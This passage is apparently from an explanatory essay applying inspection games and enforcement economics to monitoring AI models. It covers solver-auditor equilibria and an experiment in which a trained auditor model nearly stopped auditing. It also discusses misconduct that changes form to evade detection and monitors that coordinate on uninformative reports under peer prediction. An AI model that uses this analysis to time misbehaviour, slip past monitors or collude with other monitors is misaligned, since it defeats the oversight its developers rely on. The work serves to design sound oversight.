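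In an invented example, the solver gains 1 by misbehaving but loses 5 if the auditor catches it. The auditor loses 1 for each audit, gains 10 for a catch, and loses another 2 if the audited solver had behaved. Each cell below gives the solver's payoff, then the auditor's.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | −4, 9 | 1, 0 |

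No cell of the payoff table is an equilibrium. If the solver misbehaves while the auditor is not auditing, the auditor gains by starting to audit. The solver then gains by behaving, after which the auditor gains by stopping, and the solver gains by misbehaving again.

The game therefore has no equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where each player always does the same thing, but it does have one in *mixed strategies*, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A player will randomise only if both options are equally good for it on average, and this condition determines both probabilities.

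Let *G* be the solver's gain from misbehaving, *D* the penalty gap (how much less it earns after a bad verdict than after a good one), and *a* the chance of an audit. Misbehaving gains the solver *G* − *aD* on average, which is zero when

*a* = *G*/*D*

Let *R* be the auditor's reward for a catch, *F* its loss from a false alarm, *k* the cost of an audit, and *b* the chance that the solver behaves. An audit gains the auditor (1 − *b*)*R* − *bF* − *k* on average, which is zero when

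*b* = (*R* − *k*)/(*R* + *F*)

In the example, the auditor audits 1/5 = 20% of the time and the solver behaves 9/12 = 75% of the time.

The solver and the auditor each behave in a way that depends only on the other's payoffs. The solver misbehaves 25% of the time because auditing becomes worthwhile at that chance of harm. A system that adapts therefore pushes the base rate of misbehaviour toward the threshold set by the monitor's rewards.

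### Heavier penalties, fewer checks

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) analysed crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. If the chance of an audit stayed at 20%, raising the penalty gap from 5 to 10 would make the solver lose 1 on average by misbehaving, so it would stop.

But once the solver stops misbehaving, audits only lose the auditor money, so it audits less until the solver benefits from misbehaving again. In the new equilibrium, the auditor audits 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the solver still misbehaves 25% of the time. Uncaught misbehaviour therefore rises from 20% of outputs to 22.5%.

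Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for drivers who may speed and police who may enforce the limit. He argued that economists had treated the police as a risk that, like the weather, doesn't depend on what drivers do. Rewarding drivers for obeying the limit, like punishing them for speeding, reduces enforcement and leaves the rate of speeding unchanged.

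On this account, the way to reduce offending is to change the enforcer's payoffs. If the auditor's reward for a catch rises from 10 to 20, the solver behaves 86% of the time instead of 75%, and the audit rate stays at 20%. Tsebelis adds that the head of an organisation may still want heavy penalties, because they reduce the monitoring the organisation needs.

The result has limits even within the game. If the penalty gap is smaller than the gain from misbehaving, the solver always misbehaves, however often the auditor checks. Raising the gap from 0.5 to 2 in the example would cut misbehaviour from 100% to 25%. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that when both sides move at once, changing a player's own payoffs leaves that player's strategy unaffected only if policies are discrete and the change is small enough.

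Researchers also disagree about whether a single round between two players is a good model. In the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues for a repeated game. An AI model in training does face the same monitor thousands of times. But if training scores each output separately, the AI has no incentive to give up reward now to influence the monitor later, so a single round may be a reasonable approximation.

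Tsebelis cites a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, but this doesn't show that they have no effect. Laboratory experiments can isolate the mechanism better. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the prediction that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of such experiments, heavier punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders also respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore deter offenders more in practice than in theory, while still weakening the monitor's incentive to check.

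### Paying the monitor

If the monitor's payoffs determine how often the system misbehaves, the designer has to decide what to reward the monitor for. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) preferred rewarding enforcers for success to punishing them for weak enforcement. They proposed private enforcers who would keep the fines of offenders they convicted and repay the legal expenses of defendants they failed to convict.

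Letting enforcers keep the fine would make penalties effective again in the inspection game. If the auditor's reward for a catch equals the penalty gap and both rise from 5 to 10, the solver behaves 75% of the time instead of 57%, and the audit rate still falls from 20% to 10%. The heavier penalty gives the auditor more reason to check, so the solver has to misbehave less often to keep the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking.

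Penalizing false alarms has the opposite effect. If the auditor's loss from a false alarm rose from 2 to 8, the solver would behave only half the time. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) finds a similar trade-off, in which stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false positives but increase crime. But when police accountability is very low, raising it reduces both, because weak penalties also lead to poor investigations that undermine deterrence. The simple game can't show this benefit because its audits always reveal the truth.

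As described earlier, pay per catch also lowers a good monitor's pay, because good monitoring leaves less to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that enforcers can foresee this loss, so it may be impossible to get them to monitor intensively. This matters most when the monitor can anticipate the monitored system's response when choosing its checking rate.

### When the monitor moves first

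*Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase offending in an inspection game where the inspector moves first.

This can happen if, in the invented example, the auditor also loses 4 for each miss and the solver sees the audit rate before it acts. An audit rate slightly above 20% deters the solver completely, and the auditor loses about 0.6 per output on audits. At a rate slightly below 20%, the solver always misbehaves. The auditor then gains about 1.8 per output from catches, net of audits, but loses about 3.2 from misses. It prefers to deter because a loss of 0.6 is smaller than a net loss of 1.4.

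If the reward for a catch doubles to 20, the auditor gains 3.8 from catches at the lower rate and comes out 0.6 ahead, so it now does better by letting the solver misbehave. Doubling the penalty gap as well would restore deterrence. The auditor could then prevent misbehaviour with half as many audits, and it would catch less if it audited too rarely to deter misbehaviour.

| Reward for a catch | Penalty gap | Misbehaviour if both choose at once | Misbehaviour if the auditor sets its rate first |
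|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19% | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 12% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 12% | 0% |

So both earlier conclusions depend on timing. When the players choose at the same time, a larger reward for catches reduces misbehaviour and a heavier penalty doesn't affect it. When the auditor moves first, a larger reward can increase misbehaviour and a heavier penalty can prevent it.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen find that Tsebelis's irrelevance result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis claimed that it still holds when the police move first, because police who enforced the law more than the equilibrium rate would find no offenders and want to cut back. But police who can cut back after seeing how drivers respond haven't fixed their rate.

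Either timing can occur in AI training. A monitor that stays fixed while another model trains against it has in effect moved first. If both train together, the situation is closer to the simultaneous game. The perverse case in the table also requires someone to anticipate the solver's response. A training algorithm that improves the auditor only against the current solver wouldn't anticipate it, but a developer might if they tried several audit rates and kept the one that produced the highest score for catches.

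### A monitor that reads the output

In the basic game, the auditor decides whether to audit without knowing anything about the particular answer. Agarwal and colleagues note that a useful auditor flags wrong answers more often than correct ones, so the equilibrium with such an auditor needs a separate analysis.

Suppose the auditor finds 90% of misbehaviour and 5% of good behaviour suspicious, and the payoffs are unchanged from the original table. The solver then misbehaves only 1.8% of the time, so a quarter of suspicious answers involve misbehaviour, which is again the point at which auditing becomes worthwhile. The auditor audits 22% of suspicious answers and none of the others.

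| | Auditor can't tell answers apart | Auditor recognises 90%, wrongly suspects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 25% | 1.8% |
| Share of all answers audited | 20% | 1.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour caught | 20% | 20% |

The solver is just as likely to be caught as before, but with far fewer audits. Auditing is therefore worthwhile even when misbehaviour is rare. Better detection didn't help in the earlier email game because the attacker lost nothing when the filter blocked a message, whereas here the solver loses reward each time it is caught. Doubling the penalty gap would still halve the amount of auditing and leave misbehaviour at 1.8%.

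Ordinary mistakes can also keep an auditor working. Suppose the auditor again can't tell answers apart, but 30% of the solver's answers are wrong even when the solver behaves. The auditor would then benefit from checking every answer, because 30% is above the 25% threshold. Constant audits would also deter the solver from misbehaving if misbehavior made bad verdicts sufficiently more likely. Agarwal and colleagues show that this outcome is an equilibrium in pure strategies, but it is undesirable if audits are expensive.

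### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues would like the solver to behave without being audited. This isn't an equilibrium, because an unaudited solver could gain by misbehaving. But trained models change gradually, so a designer who keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the solver and monitor near that outcome before either has fully adapted. Since a model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, even a state that wouldn't last under further training could be worth reaching.

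In their experiment, a program called a *controller* chooses among eight sets of rewards, or *reward profiles*. One is a default and the other seven modify it, for example by paying the solver more to abstain or charging the auditor more for false alarms. The controller repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a profile.
2. Training updates the solver for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, then updates the auditor for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
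3. The two models attempt a separate set of problems, and the controller scores the results.
4. The controller uses the score to update its estimate for the chosen profile.

The score reflects the designer's preferences and differs from the rewards that train the models. It assigns the four outcomes the values listed earlier, from 1.0 for a correct answer with no flag to −1.0 for a missed error, and assigns 0.1 to an abstention.

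Choosing a profile is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which means repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs and learning only about the one chosen. The controller uses *Thompson sampling* to balance trying uncertain profiles against using those that have done well. For each profile, it keeps an average of past scores and draws a random number from a bell curve centred on that average. The curve is wider for profiles with less recent data. The controller then uses the profile with the highest draw. Past results lose 10% of their weight each round, because a profile that suited the models early in training may not suit them later.

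### What the experiment found

Agarwal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor read the program and wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. The researchers used existing tests to determine whether the program was correct.

They trained the pair in a single run of 80 rounds and compared it with three baselines. They then measured how often the solver gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as a share of all attempts at 200 held-out problems.

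| Training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, default rewards throughout | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest tasks, the solver trained with changing rewards answered 56.75% incorrectly, compared with 84% for the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

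The solver seems to have improved mostly by learning when to abstain, and less by learning to write better programs. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer every problem, it was wrong on 58% of the held-out set and 85% of LiveCodeBench, close to the original model's 61.9% and 85.25%. But it chose well when to abstain, since its forced answers to the problems it would have skipped were wrong 86% of the time on the held-out set and 99% of the time on LiveCodeBench.

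The baselines gave the solver little reason to abstain. Two of them rewarded neither abstaining nor wrong answers, so the solver lost nothing by guessing. The default rewards gave 0.1 for abstaining, but also 0.1 for an error the auditor missed. In a further test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for wrong answers, and it abstained on 97.5% of held-out problems. The changing rewards therefore produced a useful middle ground between always guessing and almost always abstaining.

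More abstention also had a drawback on LiveCodeBench, where the solver was right more often when it answered but solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Its value score was lower than those of the original model, the solver trained alone and the pair trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Abstaining more can lower the value score because a caught error scores 0.5 and an abstention only 0.1. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, a wrong answer scores higher on average than an abstention. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating the values when the problems change.

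#### Whether the controller deserves the credit

The controller may have contributed little by choosing among the profiles. At the end of training, its estimated scores for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random draws had a standard deviation of at least 0.3. It had used each profile between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, which is close to choosing at random. The benefit could have come simply from varying the rewards. A run that switched profiles at random would test this, but the baselines in the main comparison either kept the rewards fixed or had no auditor.

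The timing of the changes may matter too. In another comparison with about the same amount of training, 40 longer rounds did better than 80, and 160 shorter rounds did worse. This fits the idea that models need time to adapt before a profile's score means much, though it also comes from one run of each kind.

The researchers ran each method only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Their confidence intervals cover only variation between problems. They acknowledge that programming provides unusually clear verdicts and that real agents face more complicated choices. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model may not carry over to the much more capable systems that developers now monitor.

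#### An auditor that stopped auditing

The run with fixed default rewards seems to show the problem the game predicts. By round 46, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors went uncaught. Agarwal and colleagues explain that as the solver improved, the auditor had too little incentive to keep looking for errors.

However, about 60% of the solver's answers to held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so the auditor still had many errors to catch. The rewards suggest another explanation. The auditor lost nothing if it abstained on a wrong answer, lost 0.15 if it wrote a test that failed to expose the error, and lost 2 if its output was invalid. If good tests were hard to write, the auditor could do better by abstaining, however often the solver was wrong. Measuring how many bugs the auditor could find when forced to write tests would help separate the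 two explanations.

An auditor might keep checking if it also had a reason to gather information. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a monitor that uses records of past infractions to decide when and how intensively to check. What it checks now determines what records it will have later. A monitor that values this future information stays vigilant, which lowers the rate of infractions in equilibrium. If it considers only the present, its records are worthless. The auditor in the programming experiment was closer to this short-sighted monitor, because its rewards depended only on the current answer.

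### When misconduct changes form

A monitored system may also respond to being caught by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't yet recognise. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies this response in a regulated firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it, so that the regulator has to detect it again.

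When sanctions are limited, the model has three possible equilibria. The firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning its conduct indefinitely.

Better monitoring can create more work without reducing harm. Suppose a firm earns 10 for each month of harmful conduct and pays a sanction of 20 each time it is detected, and that redesigning the conduct costs 30. The firm gains from starting if it expects to earn more than 20 before detection. After that, it gains from redesigning if it expects to earn more than 50 before the next detection, since it must cover both the redesign and another sanction.

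| Average time to detection | What the firm does | Detections | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Redesigns every time | 1 a year | Continuous |
| 6 months | Redesigns every time | 2 a year | Continuous |
| 4 months | Stops after the first detection | 1 in total | 4 months |
| 1 month | Complies from the start | None | None |

Cutting the time to detection from 12 months to 6 doubles the regulator's cases and prevents no harm. Harm falls only when detection takes less than five months. Jin and colleagues similarly find that, below a threshold intensity, more monitoring can increase the workload without reducing total harm. The five-month threshold depends on the limit on sanctions. If the regulator could impose a sanction above 120, even the slowest monitoring in the table would deter the firm.

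The firm can use AI too. If AI cut the cost of a redesign in the example from 30 to 10, detection would have to take less than three months to stop the firm, so a system that takes four months would no longer work.

False alarms can have a similar effect if people have to confirm what the AI flags. Suppose a new monitor flags each redesigned practice a month sooner, but its extra false alarms add three months to the wait for human review. The total time to detection would rise from four months to six, and the firm would go back to redesigning. Jin and colleagues conclude that when human review capacity is the bottleneck, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

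*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising a new pattern of it. It argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns and that the same problem arises with phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

AI training could produce this cycle without deliberate redesign, since penalising only the misbehaviour a monitor catches favours the misbehaviour it misses. The developer would then keep updating the monitor, and the number of catches could stay high while harm didn't fall. To tell whether the updates were working, the developer would need to estimate total harm, including forms the monitor couldn't yet detect, for example by having people review cases at random.

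## Can an inspector keep a promise to inspect?

An inspector who promises to review outputs that the monitor didn't flag will usually be tempted to break the promise, because each review takes more effort than it is worth. If the inspector can commit to reviewing anyway, a fairly low rate of random review can be enough to deter carelessness and misbehaviour. Otherwise, the inspector needs another reason to keep reviewing, such as a relationship in which others notice skipped reviews, or needing the information from the reviews.

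### Why the promise is hard to keep

In the 10,000-output example, only about 0.1% of the first monitor's 9,415 unflagged outputs are harmful, so reading one costs 5 and saves 0.1 on average. Once the monitor has finished, the inspector is better off not reading them, even though the penalties for misses depend on that reading.

The reviews wouldn't be worthwhile with a careless monitor either. In the inspection game, misbehaviour rises until auditing is worthwhile. Here, if the monitor flagged nothing, 1% of the unflagged outputs would be harmful, and reviewing one would still save only 1 on average.

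An inspector who can't commit to reviewing unflagged outputs can lose a lot. Using the monitor saves 6,075 per 10,000 outputs compared with ignoring every flag, after subtracting the cost of inspections and misses. Reviewing 1% of the unflagged outputs has a net cost of about 460. If the monitor would become useless without this review, an inspector who could commit to that rate would gain about 5,600.

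The behaviour of a monitor that learns only through training depends on the penalties it has received, so it doesn't have to believe a promise to inspect. The developer is then tempted to cut the review budget before the next round of training, because it may see no harm from the cut for months.

### Which reports to verify

The theory of *costly state verification*, which Townsend introduced in 1979, is about when it is worth paying to check what someone else reports. Suppose a borrower owes 50 and has an income of either 20 or 80, which the lender can't see. A borrower who reports 20 pays only 20. The lender needs to check only the low reports, because a borrower with an income of 20 gains nothing by reporting 80. In *Relational Enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) describe such rules, under which only reports below a cutoff are checked, as one of the main findings of the early models,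 and say they have helped to explain why lenders use debt contracts.

Checking every low report would keep borrowers honest, but checking at random, as in Border and Sobel's 1987 model, costs less. Suppose a borrower with 80 keeps 30 by telling the truth, 60 by lying if the lender doesn't check, and nothing if the lender catches the lie. Lying then doesn't pay if the lender checks at least half of the low reports, so the lender can halve the cost of checking.

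The easiest thing for a monitor to do is flag nothing. The inspector reads the flags anyway and would catch false ones, but a monitor could pass every output without examining any. Random review should therefore concentrate on outputs the monitor didn't flag.

The lender has the same problem as the inspector. If the checks keep borrowers honest, every low report is true and checking it recovers nothing. Wagner and Knoepfle cite Reinganum and Wilde's 1985 result that full compliance is impossible in a single encounter if the verifier can't commit to checking.

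### Announcing an audit rate

*Audit games* and *security games* usually assume that the inspector can commit to a random inspection rate. The inspector announces the rate, and the other side observes it before acting.

In the earlier solver-auditor game, when the two choose at the same time, the auditor audits 20% of answers and the solver misbehaves 25% of the time. If the auditor instead announces a rate just above 20%, the solver stops misbehaving, and the auditor does almost no extra auditing.

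The auditor can gain from this too. If it also loses 4 for each miss, its average loss falls from 0.75 per answer to just over 0.6. But it now loses 3 on every audit and finds nothing wrong, so it has an incentive to stop auditing as soon as the solver has decided to behave.

The announced rate must be above 20%, because at exactly 20% the solver does equally well either way. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for an agency that pays benefits. It assumes that when there are several equilibria, applicants choose the one that is worst for the agency.

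In one example from Das and colleagues, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Someone who falsely claims 2 loses 4 if the agency audits them, so applicants gain by lying when the audit rate is below 25%. At exactly 25%, everyone may lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25 per applicant. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff is close to 1.875. No rate is optimal, because the agency can always save a little by moving closer to 25% from above. However, Das and colleagues give a fast method for getting as close to the best payoff as the agency likes.

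They also consider an agency with a fixed number of audits. Suppose the example has 1,000 applicants and the agency can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim 2 and the agency can audit 40% of them, which is more than enough to deter lying. But if everyone claims 2, it can audit only 20%, and applicants gain by lying. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out the second. A review quota is therefore safer as a share of outputs than as a fixed number, at least where misbehaviour can greatly increase the number of outputs to review. This matters less for random review, because a monitor that stopped flagging would only raise the number of unflagged outputs from 9,415 to 10,000.

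When the agency can commit to auditing, heavier penalties also regain their usual effect. Das and colleagues prove that raising penalties then never makes the agency worse off, because it can audit less often and still deter the same lies. The proof assumes that audits always expose a lie and that the agency knows what applicants gain from lying.

### Choosing where to look

Inspectors often have to divide their time between several places. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to allocate that time. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to randomise patrols.

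Suppose one reviewer is responsible for an AI system's coding and medical answers but can review only one kind at a time. An attacker gains 1 from a harmful coding answer and 3 from a harmful medical one, unless the reviewer is checking that kind. If the reviewer always checked medical answers, the attacker would gain 1 from coding. Splitting the time equally would be worse, since the attacker would gain 1.5 on average from medicine. The best rule is to check medical answers three quarters of the time, which limits the attacker to an average gain of 0.75 from either kind.

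Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers rarely observe the whole inspection policy. They treat full observation as a cautious assumption, since a policy that works against a well-informed attacker will probably work against others. Estimating how much harm each kind of failure would do is harder, and the best allocation depends on those estimates.

An inspector can also get more out of a small audit budget by warning people. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies hospital staff who look up patients' records without a good reason. The hospital's software raises far more alerts than auditors can check, and most are false alarms. When an alert occurs, the software may show the user a warning that the hospital might investigate, with the choice to continue or stop.

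Suppose a snooper gains 1 from an unaudited lookup and loses 4 from an audited one, so a 20% chance of an audit is needed to deter them. The hospital can audit only 10% of alerts. Without warnings, every snooper goes ahead and the auditors catch one in ten. If the hospital instead warns just under half of the users and audits only those, each warned user faces a slightly above 20% chance of an audit. The warned snoopers, nearly half of the total, then give up.

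Yan and colleagues calculated the auditor's payoff using data from 10 million real record accesses, with over 26,000 alerts, and found that warnings consistently improved it. Their model also counts the harm from warnings that put off honest staff. But the snoopers' responses come from the model, so the results don't show how real snoopers would behave. The hospital must also commit to auditing users who continue after a warning, because if warnings deter every snooper who sees one, only honest users continue and the hospital has no immediate reason to audit them.

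### Contracts with a second opinion

So far the inspector has chosen only how often to inspect. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues let a client choose both an inspection rule and the payments to a contractor. In one of their examples, a company buys code written by AI. It can test at almost no cost whether the code compiles, and then pay a skilled programmer for a second opinion.

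In the paper's numerical example, effort costs the contractor 1, and an inspection costs the client 1. Under the best contract without randomness, the client always inspects after a good first signal and pays about 16.7 if the second opinion is good too. The client's expected cost is 6.6, of which 0.6 is for inspection.

A client who can commit to random inspection can do better by inspecting half as often and paying twice as much when the second opinion is good. The contractor's expected pay stays at 6, while the inspection cost falls to 0.3. The client can keep halving the inspection rate and doubling the payment indefinitely.

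| Inspection rate after a good first signal | Payment for a good second opinion | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 167 | 6.06 |
| 1% | 1,667 | 6.006 |

There is no cheapest contract, because lowering the inspection rate further always saves a little more. Garbuz and colleagues point out that contracts near the limit are impractical, since they promise enormous payments that almost never occur. Very rare, very large penalties cause a similar problem in training, as described earlier.

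The paper shows that either of two restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists. The first is that inspection can never raise the contractor's pay. In the example, the client then inspects 62.5% of the time at a cost of 6.375. The second is that the client cannot commit to an inspection rate, so it must be willing to inspect at random without being bound to. In the example, the client then inspects 52.5% of the time at a cost of 6.315.

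The second contract removes the gain from skipping an inspection. The client pays about 10.5 if it doesn't inspect. If it does, it pays 1 for the inspection and an average of about 9.5 to the contractor, for the same total. The client therefore has no reason to inspect less often than the contractor expects.

A developer can't copy this directly, because a trained monitor's rewards are only numbers and cost the developer nothing. But an organisation can remove the inspector's gain from skipping reviews by setting aside money and staff time that can be used only for reviews, so that skipping one saves nothing. This works only if somebody protects the budget when money is short.

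### Auditing a language model's explanations

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random audits on language models. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed deals, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader could attach a short explanation and up to four claims that software could check, such as that the deal stayed within a risk limit. The software decided at random whether to audit a proposal and which claims to check.

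The theory behind the experiment is close to the solver-auditor game. Suppose a trader gains *V* from a bad deal that gets through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it, and honest and false explanations take equal effort. The trader then has no expected gain from lying when the chance of detection is at least *V*/(*V* + *L*). With *V* = 1 and *L* = 4, that minimum is 20%. If one of the four claims is false and each audit checks only one at random, the manager has to audit 80% of proposals to reach 20% detection. If each audit checked all four claims, the manager would have to audit only 20% of proposals.

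Bańka and Chudziak report that approvals of borderline deals collapsed when the trader couldn't attach claims, and recovered when it could. This result is due in large part to the test's design. The manager's rules required it to reject borderline proposals without checkable claims, and all the borderline deals in the test were within the limits, so approving them was always right.

The evidence on deterrence is also limited. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random audits deter deception, but they report few bad approvals at any audit intensity, so it's hard to tell how much the audits contributed. The experiment doesn't test whether an inspector would keep a promise to inspect, because the software carried out the audits automatically.

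### When others can see a skipped review

An inspector who deals repeatedly with the same party may keep a promise to inspect because breaking it would damage the relationship. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, a firm must maintain a standard, and a regulator can verify this only by paying for an inspection. Lapses start and end at random, but they start less often if the firm makes an effort. The regulator inspects on predictable dates. If a date passes without an inspection, the firm concludes that the regulator has stopped watching, and the relationship breaks down. The regulator therefore inspects on time, and the firm makes full effort and reports its own lapses, since reporting them reduces the fine.

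Predictable inspections work here because the firm can tell at once when the regulator skips one. If the dates were random, a late inspection would look like chance. Wagner and Knoepfle prove that a regulator who can't commit gains nothing by randomising, whereas one who can commit saves money by doing so.

Random review of unflagged outputs is hard to sustain in this way, because a skipped review looks much like one that found nothing. Suppose the monitor handles successive batches of 10,000 outputs and would become useless if it stopped expecting review. Suppose also the inspector gives each batch 10% less weight than the one before. An inspector who secretly stops reviewing saves the net cost of review until somebody notices, and then loses the benefit of the monitor.

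| | Review 1% | Review 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of review per batch | 461 | 4,608 |
| Keeping the promise pays if others would notice within | 24 batches | 2 batches |
| Batches without a discovered miss needed to be 95% sure that review has stopped | 30 | 3 |

In both cases, someone who saw only the penalties for misses would notice skipped inspections too late to make the inspector keep the promise. A public record of each completed review would solve this, since anyone could notice a missing review after one batch.

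The firm's lapses also have to last long enough for the next inspection to find them. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, as changes become more frequent, the cost of keeping the firm honest eventually rises without limit, because a firm that has lapsed can hope to recover before the next inspection. Scheduled tests therefore suit lasting faults, such as a monitor that no longer recognises one kind of harm after retraining. For individual misses, the inspector can set the review date in advance but draw a random sample from stored outputs, since the monitor can't change what it has already flagged.

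### When the inspector wants the information

An inspector may also review outputs to learn whether something has changed. Reviewing 1% of the unflagged outputs costs about 470 and directly prevents only about 10 in harm. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor has developed a blind spot that would cause 20,000 in harm before anyone noticed, and the review has a 50% chance of revealing it in time to prevent that harm. The information is then worth 500 on average, so the inspector will do the review without having promised to.

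Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, find that this motive keeps an inspector vigilant and so deters misconduct. In their model, opportunities to break a rule arise only when the risk is high, and the inspector can't directly observe when the risk rises. Catching someone reveals that the risk is high. If monitoring catches nobody, the inspector gradually grows more confident that the risk is low. A short-sighted inspector then stops looking and can't tell when the risk rises again, whereas one who values the information keeps monitoring at a reduced rate.

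The deterrence depends on the inspector knowing more than the people being monitored. If those people see the same records, they can work out when the inspector is likely to look and adjust their behaviour, which removes the deterrence. An inspector who relies on curiosity should therefore keep past findings private, but one who relies on reputation needs to show that reviews took place. Publishing the number of completed reviews but not their results may achieve both.

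The risk also has to keep changing, because an inspector who became certain that a monitor was reliable, and would stay reliable, would have nothing left to learn by inspecting.

### Automatic reviews and outside auditors

Software can take the decision to review away from the inspector. It can draw a random sample of the unflagged outputs and block the next batch until somebody has recorded a verdict on each sampled output. This works only if the inspector cannot switch the rule off and reviewers actually read the outputs they judge. A manager could test whether they do by adding a few outputs known to be harmful.

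The promise may not be needed if a model does the reviewing. In the example, an unflagged output is worth reading whenever the cost is below about 0.1. A model that could check one for 0.05 would save money on every review, provided it recognised the harm the monitor had missed.

An outside auditor is another possibility, but each way of paying one has a drawback. With one miss in about 940 unflagged outputs, an auditor paid only for misses would need more than 4,700 for each to cover a cost of 5 per review. Paying for each completed review avoids such large payments but gives the auditor a reason to skim. Wagner and Knoepfle mention inspection records that the public can verify, and also separating those who plan inspections from those who carry them out. A planner who doesn't pay for the inspections has less reason to shrink the sample.

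Outside auditors can also stop inspecting. Wagner and Knoepfle describe how, to save money, the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let aircraft makers certify their own planes. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed the crashes largely on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

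## Can several monitors discipline one another?

A second monitor can replace much of a person's inspection, provided both monitors examine the outputs and make different mistakes. Giving them a reason to examine the outputs is difficult. Monitors rewarded only for agreeing with each other may do better by agreeing on something easy and irrelevant, so the designer usually needs another source of knowledge, such as occasional checks against the truth.

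Suppose two monitors each flag 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, like the first monitor in the 10,000-output example, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Only one flags | 18 | 941 | 2% |
| Neither flags | 1 | 8,935 | 0.01% |

With the earlier fixed costs (100 for a miss, 20 for a mistaken stop and 5 for an inspection), the inspector's lowest-cost policy is to stop the 106 outputs that both monitors flag and let the rest through, without reading any of them. This costs about 2,400, compared with 3,900 for reading one monitor's flags, but it lets through 19 harmful outputs instead of 10.

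### Paying monitors to predict each other

If nobody inspects anything, the designer can base rewards only on the monitors' reports. Rewarding plain agreement fails here because when one monitor finds an output suspicious, the other flags it only 18% of the time, so a monitor rewarded for matching would never flag.

*Peer prediction* avoids this problem by treating each monitor's report as a forecast of the other monitor's report. In the version that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the designer scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Here, a flag would count as an 18% forecast that the other monitor also flags, and no flag as a 5% forecast. If the other monitor is honest, a monitor's forecast is right only when its own report is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

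Never flagging is also an equilibrium, and it gives each monitor a higher average reward. Under the quadratic rule, that reward is 0.997 if neither monitor ever flags and 0.946 if both are honest. Such an equilibrium is called *uninformative* because the reports contain no information about the outputs.

Some newer mechanisms subtract the agreement that would occur by chance, which they estimate from reports on different outputs. A monitor that never flags then scores zero, while two honest monitors score 0.014 each. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people can also coordinate on things they notice without effort. For example, students who grade each other's essays can coordinate on length and formatting.

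Suppose both monitors flag every output whose file name has an even number of letters, about half of all outputs. They always agree, and would agree half the time by chance, so each scores 0.5, which is 35 times the honest score.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider mechanisms that use only the participants' reports and don't rely on knowing how the participants' observations are distributed. No such mechanism can guarantee that honest reporting earns the most, because the reports don't reveal which observation they are based on. If the useful observation takes effort, there is always some setting in which everyone earns more by reporting an easy one.

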